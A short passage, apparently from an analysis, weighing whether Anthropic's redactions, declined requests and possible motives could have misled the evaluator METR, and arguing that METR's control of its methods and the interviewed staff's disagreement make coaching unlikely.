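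Anthropic's redactions could have misled readers of the public version, but not METR, which saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it. Anthropic could have misled METR by declining requests, and it had possible motives, since a share sale was under way and its chief executive was publicly calling for a slower pace. But METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and the staff it interviewed disagreed about how much AI was contributing. Their accounts would probably have been more consistent if Anthropic had coached them.
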